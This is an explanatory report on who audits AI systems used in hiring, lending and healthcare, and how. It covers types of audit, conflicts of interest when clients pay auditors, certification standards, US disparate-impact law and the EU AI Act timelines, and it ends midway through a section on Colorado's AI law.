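# Auditing AI Systems in Hiring, Lending and Healthcare: Who Does It and How

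## What an AI audit is and which decisions it covers

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. Employers, lenders and hospitals use algorithms to make or shape decisions about individual people, who can rarely tell whether the algorithm worked properly. Audits are one way to find out. The three settings differ in what the algorithm produces, who acts on it and what the person affected learns afterwards.

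In hiring, the output is often a score. Eightfold AI, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to sort job applications. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are suing the company. According to their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the software rates each applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success" in the job. They allege that employers typically look only at the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before a person opens the application. They also allege that applicants never see the score or the data behind it, and so cannot correct mistakes. No court has yet tested these allegations. Eightfold told Fortune (2026) that it uses only data that candidates share or customers provide, that it does not scrape social media, and that the claims have no merit.

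A lender's model usually estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. The lender picks a cutoff, and its software or a loan officer refuses applications with a higher estimated risk. In the United States, a refused borrower learns more than a job applicant does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the borrower to the specific reasons for the refusal, but a borrower told "income too low" still can't tell whether the lender approved other people with the same income. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people inspect and correct the reports that companies compile on them. It covers employment and insurance as well as credit, which is why Kistler and Bhaumik can invoke it.

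A patient may not learn that a model affected their care. Suppose a hospital uses a model to search its records for patients who need extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the care programme's staff contact those who score above a threshold. Patients below the threshold have not been refused anything, so nobody writes to them, and they may not know the programme exists.

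In hiring, lending and healthcare, an unfair pattern shows up only when someone compares many decisions. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022), a survey of the people and firms that audit AI systems, cites documented cases in which automated systems wrongly denied mortgages and kidney transplants to people of colour.

### What counts as an audit

Costanza-Chock and colleagues define an AI audit as a process in which an auditor evaluates an automated system "according to a specific set of criteria". The auditor then gives findings and recommendations to the audited organisation, the public, or another party such as a regulator or a court. Both the criteria and the reporting are essential, so an engineer who reviews a hiring model but reports nothing has not audited it, and neither has a critic who calls the model unfair without stating a standard.

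Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-matching software, adopts one that also requires an audit to be independent and to aim at holding someone accountable. How much this excludes depends on what "independent" means. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) point out in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* that in financial auditing, a company's own auditors count as independent if they work separately from the department they examine. The broader definition has the practical advantage of covering companies' reviews of themselves without prejudging the quality of those reviews.

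Several other exercises resemble audits, and practitioners often use the terms interchangeably. A bank about to introduce a credit model might go through all of them. Before launch, its staff write down whom the model could harm and how, which is called a risk assessment or impact assessment. In financial auditing, this is only one part of the planning. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adds that impact assessments are more open-ended than audits and that organisations normally carry them out on themselves.

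When a bank's engineers run a model on past loans to see how well its predictions match who repaid, they are doing a product test. An auditor may do the same calculation, but also compares the result with a criterion (such as a legal limit, a company policy or a claim in the seller's brochure) and reports whether the system meets it.

In certification, a body formally declares that a product conforms to a standard, and the seller can show customers the certificate. The EU's AI Act requires something close to this, a "conformity assessment" of high-risk systems before they go on the market. In certain cases an outside organisation, a "notified body", carries out the assessment, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). The provider signs a declaration of conformity and the system bears a CE label. The meaning of "audit" remains unsettled, however, and *Addressing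 the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit policy, counts risk assessment, conformity assessment and certification as types of audit.

A company that advertises an audit may therefore mean any of these things. Critics use the term "audit washing" for cases where a weak or narrow audit lends credibility to a poor system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* cites studies of New York City's law on hiring tools which found that an audit could satisfy the law and still assess bias incompletely.

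Audits also differ in what they examine. An algorithmic audit covers the data, performance and outcomes of one or more systems. A governance audit covers the organisation: how it develops and approves its systems, who is responsible for them and what records it keeps. Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries. Ten of the organisations did governance audits, five did algorithmic audits, four did both, and four sold auditing software. Neither kind of audit can replace the other. A lender may have a model committee, a written policy and well-kept minutes while its model refuses far too many applicants from one group. A model that passes every test may also go wrong months later if nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

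### Internal, commissioned and outside audits

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, also known as first-party audits. They can in principle see everything and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public seldom hears what they find. One exception was Amazon, which was reported in 2018 to have abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after finding in an internal review that it discriminated against women.

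In a commissioned, or second-party, audit, the organisation hires a firm or researcher to do the work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe two such audits, commissioned by pymetrics and HireVue, which both sell candidate-screening tools. The computer scientists whom pymetrics hired examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. HireVue's auditor, a consultancy called ORCAA, read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Other researchers objected when pymetrics marketed its study as a "third-party audit", since the company had paid for it and several employees were co-authors. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its results, and the company put the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

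Third-party audits are done by people who have no contract with the organisation, such as journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed a score that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the outsiders who are free to publish have the least access to the system.

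Not everyone uses the numbered labels in the same way. Raji and colleagues call an audit second-party when a contractual counterparty carries it out or pays for it, as when a city checks software it is buying. They call it third-party when an ostensibly independent body is engaged to do it, and they note that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. An auditor hired by the vendor can therefore be "second-party" in one scheme and "third-party" in another. It is safer to ask who chose the auditor, who paid and who may read the report than to rely on the label.

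### Where the idea came from

One method of auditing AI comes from research on discrimination. To find out whether landlords or employers treat people differently by race, researchers send them pairs of testers who are closely matched except for race. A single pair proves little, since a landlord may have let the flat between the two visits, but a consistent difference in treatment over many pairs is evidence of discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces algorithm audits to these studies. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of software, with methods that ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with the system and recording how it responded. An auditor of a hiring tool can submit thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name.

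This method needs no permission from the company, but it reveals more about what a system does than about why. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social media platform's partly published code, notes that the vast majority of audits of online platforms still infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs.

The other model came from accounting, where the auditor works with the organisation's cooperation. Schiff and colleagues describe three stages in a financial audit. In the planning stage, the auditor gets to know the organisation and makes an initial assessment of the risks. The auditor then performs the audit by settling the scope and collecting evidence, and finally reports the results, usually in a document for the board of directors and other interested parties. A widely cited 2020 framework for internal AI audits, by Deborah Raji and colleagues, follows much the same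 process but names its stages differently: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

AI auditors have adopted the early stages more fully than the last. Almost every audit discussed in Schiff and colleagues' interviews produced a technical report, but nearly all the reports were for the client's internal use, which made the audits much more private than the audit of a listed company's accounts. Many auditors had no specific measure of whether an audit had succeeded. The interviews date from 2022 and cover only the private sector, so practice may have changed where laws now require publication.

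### Vendors and deployers

A vendor builds and sells a system. A deployer is the employer, lender or hospital that uses it on people. One organisation can be both, as when a bank develops its own credit model. In hiring the two are often separate, so an auditor needs both the vendor, which has the model, and the deployer, which knows how it set the system up and what happened to the applicants afterwards.

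The split also makes it harder to say who is responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company. In November 2026 filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday answers that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". It adds that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the features in dispute. Two companies built those features, so "the vendor" may be more than one firm.

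### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An auditor's checks depend largely on what the law forbids. A protected group is defined by a trait on which the law prohibits discrimination. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of such a trait, as when an employer instructs its software to rank women lower. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately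 excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. An AI model can also disadvantage a racial group without anyone intending it, even if it never receives anyone's race, by using a proxy, an input such as a postcode that is correlated with race.

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out. Suppose that a retailer's screening tool advances 50 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women. (Auditors would report an impact ratio of 0.6, well under the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule of thumb treats as a warning sign.)

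1. The women who sue must show that this particular practice causes the disparity. A count of how few women work at the company will not do, because poor advertising or some other stage of hiring might explain it.
2. The retailer must then show that the tool is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might offer evidence that people with high scores go on to do the job better.
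3. If the retailer manages that, the women can still win. They have to show that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, say the same tool without its penalty for career breaks.

Much of the technical work in an audit consists of measuring the gap between groups, checking whether the score predicts what it should, and searching for a less discriminatory alternative.

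The federal government is challenging the doctrine. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the hiring-test guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It reads the second step as requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose, a test that few screening tools would fail.

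For now, the opinion changes which cases the federal government pursues more than it changes the law. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that it is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that applicants can still bring private claims and claims under state law. The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

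Other statutes apply to lending and healthcare. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to hospitals that take federal money. The Justice Department interprets Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and in December 2025 it rescinded the parts of its Title VI regulations that went further.

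## Who the auditors are and who pays them

Nobody needs a licence to work as an AI auditor in the United States or Britain. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, which includes audits, testing and certification. The market was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but firms that independently check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of it.

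| Auditor | Who hires or funds it | What it can see | Who reads the findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house risk or audit team | The company, as employees | In principle, everything | Managers, sometimes the board | Amazon's review of its CV-screening tool |
| Specialist audit firm | The vendor or deployer | Whatever the contract allows | The client, and anyone the client chooses | ORCAA, for HireVue |
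| Accounting or consulting firm | The client, often alongside other work | Documents, staff and some data | The client's managers and board | Business for Social Responsibility, on Facebook's effects in Myanmar |
| Law firm | A client seeking advice, or the parties to an agreement | What the client or the agreement provides | Usually the client, in confidence | Relman Colfax, on the lender Upstart |
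| Software seller | The client, by subscription | Data that the client loads | The client's data scientists | Fiddler |
| Academics | Universities and grant-makers | Mostly public outputs | Other researchers, the press, regulators | The *Gender Shades* study of face-analysis software |
| Journalists | News organisations | Public outputs, records and leaks | The public | The Markup, on mortgage approvals |
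| Civil-rights groups | Donors and members | Public outputs, and what a lawsuit yields | Courts, regulators, the public | National Fair Housing Alliance, on Facebook's advertising |

Bank examiners and the organisations that accredit hospitals do related work.

In-house auditors have the best access, but Farley and Lansang (2025) warn in *AI Auditing* that the company may pick whichever standard its model already meets and announce that it has passed, and that its lawyers may prefer not to learn of a fault that could later make the company liable. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed warnings about bias from its own researchers.

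The same worry can keep specialist firms from being hired. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, on lawyers who fear losing "plausible deniability" if an audit finds a problem the company can't fix. O'Neil called this the most common reason for not getting a job. A company that hires a specialist can still limit the work. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed HireVue's documentation for just one of its candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

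Large accounting firms have more general auditing experience, but that is little help if managers control what the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite a study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' inspections of factory labour conditions, which missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews.

Clients can often keep a law firm's findings confidential as legal advice, but an agreement with an opponent can lead to their publication. Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, published its reports on the lender Upstart under an agreement between Upstart and two campaign groups. Software sellers usually supply a testing package and leave the client to run it, so the result depends on which measures the seller built in. As many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, according to a World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK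 government.

Academics, journalists and civil-rights groups choose their own questions, and sometimes they notice what official testers have overlooked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition for years without comparing demographic groups. It began comparing them after *Gender Shades*, and in 2019 it reported that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. But outsiders depend on access that a company can withdraw. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its allies needed a legal settlement before they could properly examine how Facebook delivered adverts.

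### What 34 auditors said in 2022

Schiff and colleagues give the most detailed account of how hired and in-house auditors work. They invited 100 auditors to take part, interviewed 34 of them between April and August 2022, and published the results in December 2024. The interviewees worked at 23 organisations, nine of them in the United States, six in Spain, three in Canada, and the rest in Britain, Australia, India and Singapore. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies and five audited themselves. Thirteen of the 23 were start-ups.

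Most of the auditors said regulation drove demand. They mentioned the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, most often. Reputation came second, and clients often called after a public outcry. Few auditors thought investors or boards played a major part, though several said a single committed executive could be decisive. An auditor in Singapore said companies that first sought audits out of fear of the press or regulators soon realised they did not want to use models that were "just not good".

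The audits concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability (whether anyone can say why a model produced a given result). Regulators emphasise these topics, and auditors can test them most easily. The most common checks were for disparate impact and other statistical measures of fairness. Auditors put a lot of effort into listing risks, less into measuring them and much less into reducing them. When a fairer model was less accurate, the client decided how much accuracy to give up.

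Auditors talked mainly to data scientists, engineers, and risk and compliance staff, and sought out members of the public in only a few cases. As a result, they can miss whole categories of failure. If an online application form does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader, that applicant never submits it and so is missing from the data auditors use to calculate selection rates. Talking to a few applicants would reveal the problem more easily than any statistical test.

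Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and some of them said they had not thought about the question before. Others considered an audit successful if they finished the report or if the client acted on the recommendations. One American auditor described removing 20 inputs from a client's model and adjusting its settings, which greatly reduced its disparate impact. The client decided whether to publish the findings, and the researchers describe external reporting as "mostly hypothetical".

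Many clients were not ready for an audit. They had no list of their models, could not say where the training data came from, or could not find the people who had made the design decisions. Auditors spent much of their time persuading clients to keep basic records. Audits took from a few weeks to more than a year, and one auditor returned to find that several of the systems were no longer in use.

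Schiff and colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn, company websites and personal contacts, so their study cannot show how common each practice was across the industry. It is more convincing about the weaknesses auditors admitted in their own work. Many said they might not be doing "true" auditing, because they also sold advice to the companies they examined. The researchers interpret this as a stage in the growth of a young profession, whose members were working out how to apply vague rules without an agreed method.

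### What has changed since

More people now ask for audits. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors want evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to include AI governance in contracts. techUK is a trade association with an interest in the market's growth, but this would be a change from 2022, when few auditors mentioned investors. Some results are also now public because New York City requires employers to publish summaries of their bias audits. A few firms conduct most of these audits.

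Ojewale and others interviewed 35 auditors for a 2024 study, cited by Verma and colleagues, and found plenty of tools for evaluating AI but not enough support for holding anyone accountable. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on interviews with ten experts on AI evaluation, found that people judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and impressions of their work. Companies still decide whether outsiders can see their proprietary models. The experts also said that other auditors read evaluation reports more than policymakers do.

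Researchers have started to include affected people in audits. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure with interview questions for everyone involved, from executives to the communities that a system affects. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts to assess the procedure. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, but this is early evidence from two trials, both run by the procedure's designers. They describe training and accreditation for auditors as "nascent".

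The audited company still pays for most third-party algorithmic audits, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026).

### What qualifies an auditor

Most available certificates cover a company or a person, and few cover a particular model. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for an AI "management system", which is how an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI work, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. If a hospital is considering sepsis-warning software from a vendor with this certificate, it knows that an outside body has checked how the vendor manages its AI, but not how many cases of sepsis the software misses or whether it misses more of them in Black patients.

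In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, quotes the requirements in a checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certification body may not sell its certification clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". If it has done a company's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying that company.

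The checklist also requires every member of an audit team to know about AI, management systems and the principles of auditing. The team needs technical knowledge of the activity being audited, such as medical imaging, but not every member has to have it. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system responsible. The rules don't require anyone to recalculate a model's error rates.

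A national accreditation body checks the certifiers. In Britain this is UKAS, which granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, the British standards organisation. BSI (2025) announced this in November, and Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported in March that a second certifier had been accredited. In the sepsis example, UKAS has assessed BSI and BSI has assessed the vendor, but the vendor may be the only one of the three that has tested the software.

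Other schemes examine the product more directly. IEEE, the engineers' association, runs CertifAIEd, which assesses particular AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. BSI also sells a separate service that tests algorithms and datasets and, according to the UK government, uses an international standard for measuring bias. A buyer can learn something about the model from such results, but only about the version and data that the assessor examined. A hospital whose patients differ from the test population would still need to run its own check.

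Certificates for individuals show what someone has studied. Until recently, no UKAS-accredited body issued one for AI assurance. PECB (2026), a certification company, says that in August it became the first to gain accreditation for certifying people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes criteria for AI audits and trains people to apply them. Auditors can also join a professional association, the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. ForHumanity training or membership of the association may reassure a client, but neither is evidence about any model the auditor has examined.

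The British government wants to turn this mixture into a profession. Its roadmap considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Audits vary so much between clients that a certified method might not fit, and official approval of a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. In 2026, the government convened a consortium for an initial year. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium's members will write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills auditors need, and work out what information clients must give them. Registration would come later, and would give auditors something to lose by doing poor work, which most AI auditors don't have now.

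### When the client chooses the auditor

An auditor who relies on a client for future contracts has a reason to go easy on the client's model. The auditor can do this without falsifying anything, by agreeing to a narrow question, such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and leaving aside whether its scores predict anything about the job. Raji and colleagues point out that pymetrics helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". They argue that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one the company does itself if the company picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access.

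The evidence that payment affects findings comes mostly from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that fails them. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were also more lenient with sites they had visited before. Nobody has run a comparable study on AI audits, but the incentives are much the same. An AI auditor also has more discretion than an emissions tester, because there is often no agreed limit to test against.

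*Who Audits Whom* grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a team that reviews its own work, followed by a second team with the same boss, and then an outside organisation that the company pays. The highest is an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that can enforce its access rights. The paper also raises a newer concern, that an AI auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it examines is likely to share that system's blind spots, even if its contract makes it look independent.

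Even so, there is a serious case for commissioned audits. An uninvited outsider can show that a credit model rejects more applicants from one neighbourhood, but usually can't tell whether the cause is old data, a badly chosen input or a real difference in repayment. A hired auditor may be able to examine the model itself and find out. Farley and Lansang argue that hired auditors are the best basis for regulation because they have both access and some detachment, provided that the law requires audits and the government supervises the auditors. Smaller employers and lenders often can't afford their own expert team, and public agencies don't have the staff to take over all this work. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that an outside check also helps customers who cannot verify a vendor's claims themselves.

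However, the argument for hired auditors is largely that they get access, and a company can give access to an auditor it did not choose. Raji and colleagues found that every third-party audit system they surveyed in other fields, from nursing homes to company accounts, gave auditors some access to confidential information. In several of those systems, the auditor was a public inspector.

### Remedies tested in financial auditing

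Financial auditors have faced the same conflict for much longer. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Many people blamed the audit failure on Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

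Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI. It would vet auditors, set standards for their work, discipline those who break the rules and decide whether they can sell other services to the companies they audit. They also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that regulators know where to look, and a register of audit results, with at least a summary open to the public or to approved readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an "auditor of auditors" to oversee those who audit the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The paper does not deal specifically with hiring, credit or clinical tools, but the same conflict of interest arises over who pays the auditor.

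The PCAOB's record gives some support to the idea. One study found that its inspections raised audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. Another found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who were mostly abroad. But the board's inspectors can compare an audit with detailed professional rules. An AI board would first have to write such rules, including how large a gap between groups an auditor must report.

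Accreditation of auditors is almost universal in other fields. In Raji and colleagues' survey, every scheme that let the audited company choose and pay its auditor also required the auditor to be accredited. It is less clear that entry requirements improve auditors' work. Several studies found that tightening or loosening the licensing rules for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. The evidence for training is better, as well-trained teams of supply-chain inspectors found significantly more violations.

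The evidence also favours banning auditors from selling other services to their clients. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy more from them later, and emissions-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. One study of takeovers found no such effect on the quality of independent experts' reports. ISO/IEC 42006 already imposes such a ban on certification bodies, but many of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed combined auditing with consulting and hoped for further work from the same client.

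Disclosing fees is cheaper but probably less effective. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to reveal their financial ties to the companies they examine. Enron made a similar disclosure in its 2001 proxy statement, which showed that it paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The company collapsed before the end of the year. Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it, and a rejected job applicant cannot demand a different auditor.

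Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. This deals with auditors who hope for a job at a client, but not with audit firms that hope for another contract. Making companies change audit firms regularly would address that. Sarbanes-Oxley requires only the lead partner to rotate, and the results have been mixed. One study found few benefits overall, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that the new partners noticed more errors. Changing auditors also loses knowledge of the client, and a new auditor may need months just to understand how a bank's data fit together.

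The most direct remedy is to stop the company from choosing or paying its auditor. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own. In the trial, some factories instead received an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors reported pollution more accurately, but because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. US financial auditing offers no test of the idea because listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, though Sarbanes-Oxley requires them to do so through a committee of independent directors.

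Someone else would then have to pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and large customers as possibilities, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. They think insurers deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This incentive works best for harms that lead to claims. If a model wrongly leaves a patient off a list for extra care, the patient may never find out and so never make a claim.

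## Which laws require an audit and which leave assessment to the company

Few laws require an outside audit of a company's hiring, lending or medical AI. More often, the law requires the company to assess the system itself, or only to inform the people affected. Which requirements apply depends on what the system is used to decide, where the people affected are, and whether the company built or bought the system.

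An employer that uses one CV-ranking tool in New York, Denver, Berlin and Atlanta would face different rules in each city. In New York, Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year. In Denver, from January 2027, the employer will have to give applicants notice and an explanation if the tool materially influences its decisions. In Berlin, EU law will require the vendor to assess the tool and the employer to supervise its use, but not before December 2027. In Atlanta, federal law lets a rejected applicant sue for discrimination but doesn't require an audit. Where the vendor is based matters less. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers an American vendor if employers use the tool's output in the EU.

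### Why the EU calls these systems high-risk

The AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. The list includes recruiting and selecting staff, because these decisions shape people's careers and a model can repeat past discrimination. It also includes judging a person's creditworthiness, because a refusal can shut someone out of housing and other essentials.

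Medical software usually qualifies as high-risk under a different rule, which covers an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to check that device. Software that looks for tumours in scans would normally count. The tool that selects patients for extra calls from a nurse is harder to classify, since it may not be a medical device if it only helps a hospital allocate staff time. Annex III does cover AI used for emergency triage and for public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare.

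A vendor can declare that a tool on the Act's Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The vendor must write down its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. Systems that profile individuals don't qualify for this exemption, which rules out most CV-ranking and credit-scoring tools.

A deployer can also take on a vendor's duties. A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both, and an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may too. If the employer does, the 2026 amendments require the chatbot's developer to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and allow technical access for testing, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

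### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must establish that it meets the Act's requirements. For a CV-ranking tool, this means that the vendor has:

- identified the risks and taken steps to control them
- examined the training data for errors and bias
- written technical documentation and instructions for employers
- built in automatic logs and a way for staff to oversee and override the tool
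- tested its accuracy, reliability and security

The vendor also needs a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. In the conformity assessment, the vendor checks these procedures and the tool against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. The Act does not define how large a gap between groups is too large. European standards bodies are behind schedule in turning the Act's general wording into technical specifications.

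Under the EU AI Act, vendors of hiring and credit tools carry out the entire assessment themselves. Among the Annex III uses, outside bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. The Act's drafters limited outside assessment at first because existing certifiers had mostly worked on product safety. Nobody outside the company has to read the vendor's documentation before the tool goes on sale, though a national authority can demand it later.

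Medical devices get a more demanding check. The notified body that examines a device under device law must also examine it against the AI Act's requirements. It can inspect the training data, run its own tests and, if all other ways of checking compliance are insufficient, look inside the trained model. The vendor still chooses and pays the notified body, so the conflict of interest that affects commissioned audits remains.

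### What EU employers, lenders and hospitals must do

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

Before a lender first uses a model to judge creditworthiness, it must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the model, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. It must report the results to a national authority. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do the same for most Annex III systems, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

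Much of this may repeat work companies already have to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment before a company uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. That includes systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The company does the assessment itself and need not publish it, but must consult the data protection authority if it can't reduce the risk. The 2026 amendments let a lender reuse relevant parts of this assessment in its fundamental rights assessment.

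The amendments also allow employers, lenders and other deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Deployers don't have to run such a test. The conditions also bar any other party from accessing the data, which could make it harder for a deployer to use an outside auditor.

The EU does require independent audits under the Digital Services Act. Very large online platforms must pay for one at least once a year, and the auditor must not have sold them related non-audit services in the previous 12 months. LinkedIn is one of these platforms, but its auditors examine how it manages risks across the platform, not whether a particular employer's screening tool is fair.

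### The dates now in force

The European Union's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to Annex III uses, which include hiring and credit systems, and a year later to products, which include medical devices. A postponement that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the deadlines to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems and August 2, 2028 for medical devices. The European Union said technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that this would have made compliance much more expensive.

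Some hiring and credit tools may never have to comply. If a vendor puts a tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model until then. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

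The date for medical devices may also be dropped. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to free them from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though it could later add specific rules for AI, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026 and largely kept the original proposal. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose work under the reform, but the exemption would remove AI-specific requirements in healthcare, the only one of the three settings where an outsider has to check them.

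### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required vendors and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required deployers to complete an impact assessment every year, but would have let them do it themselves.

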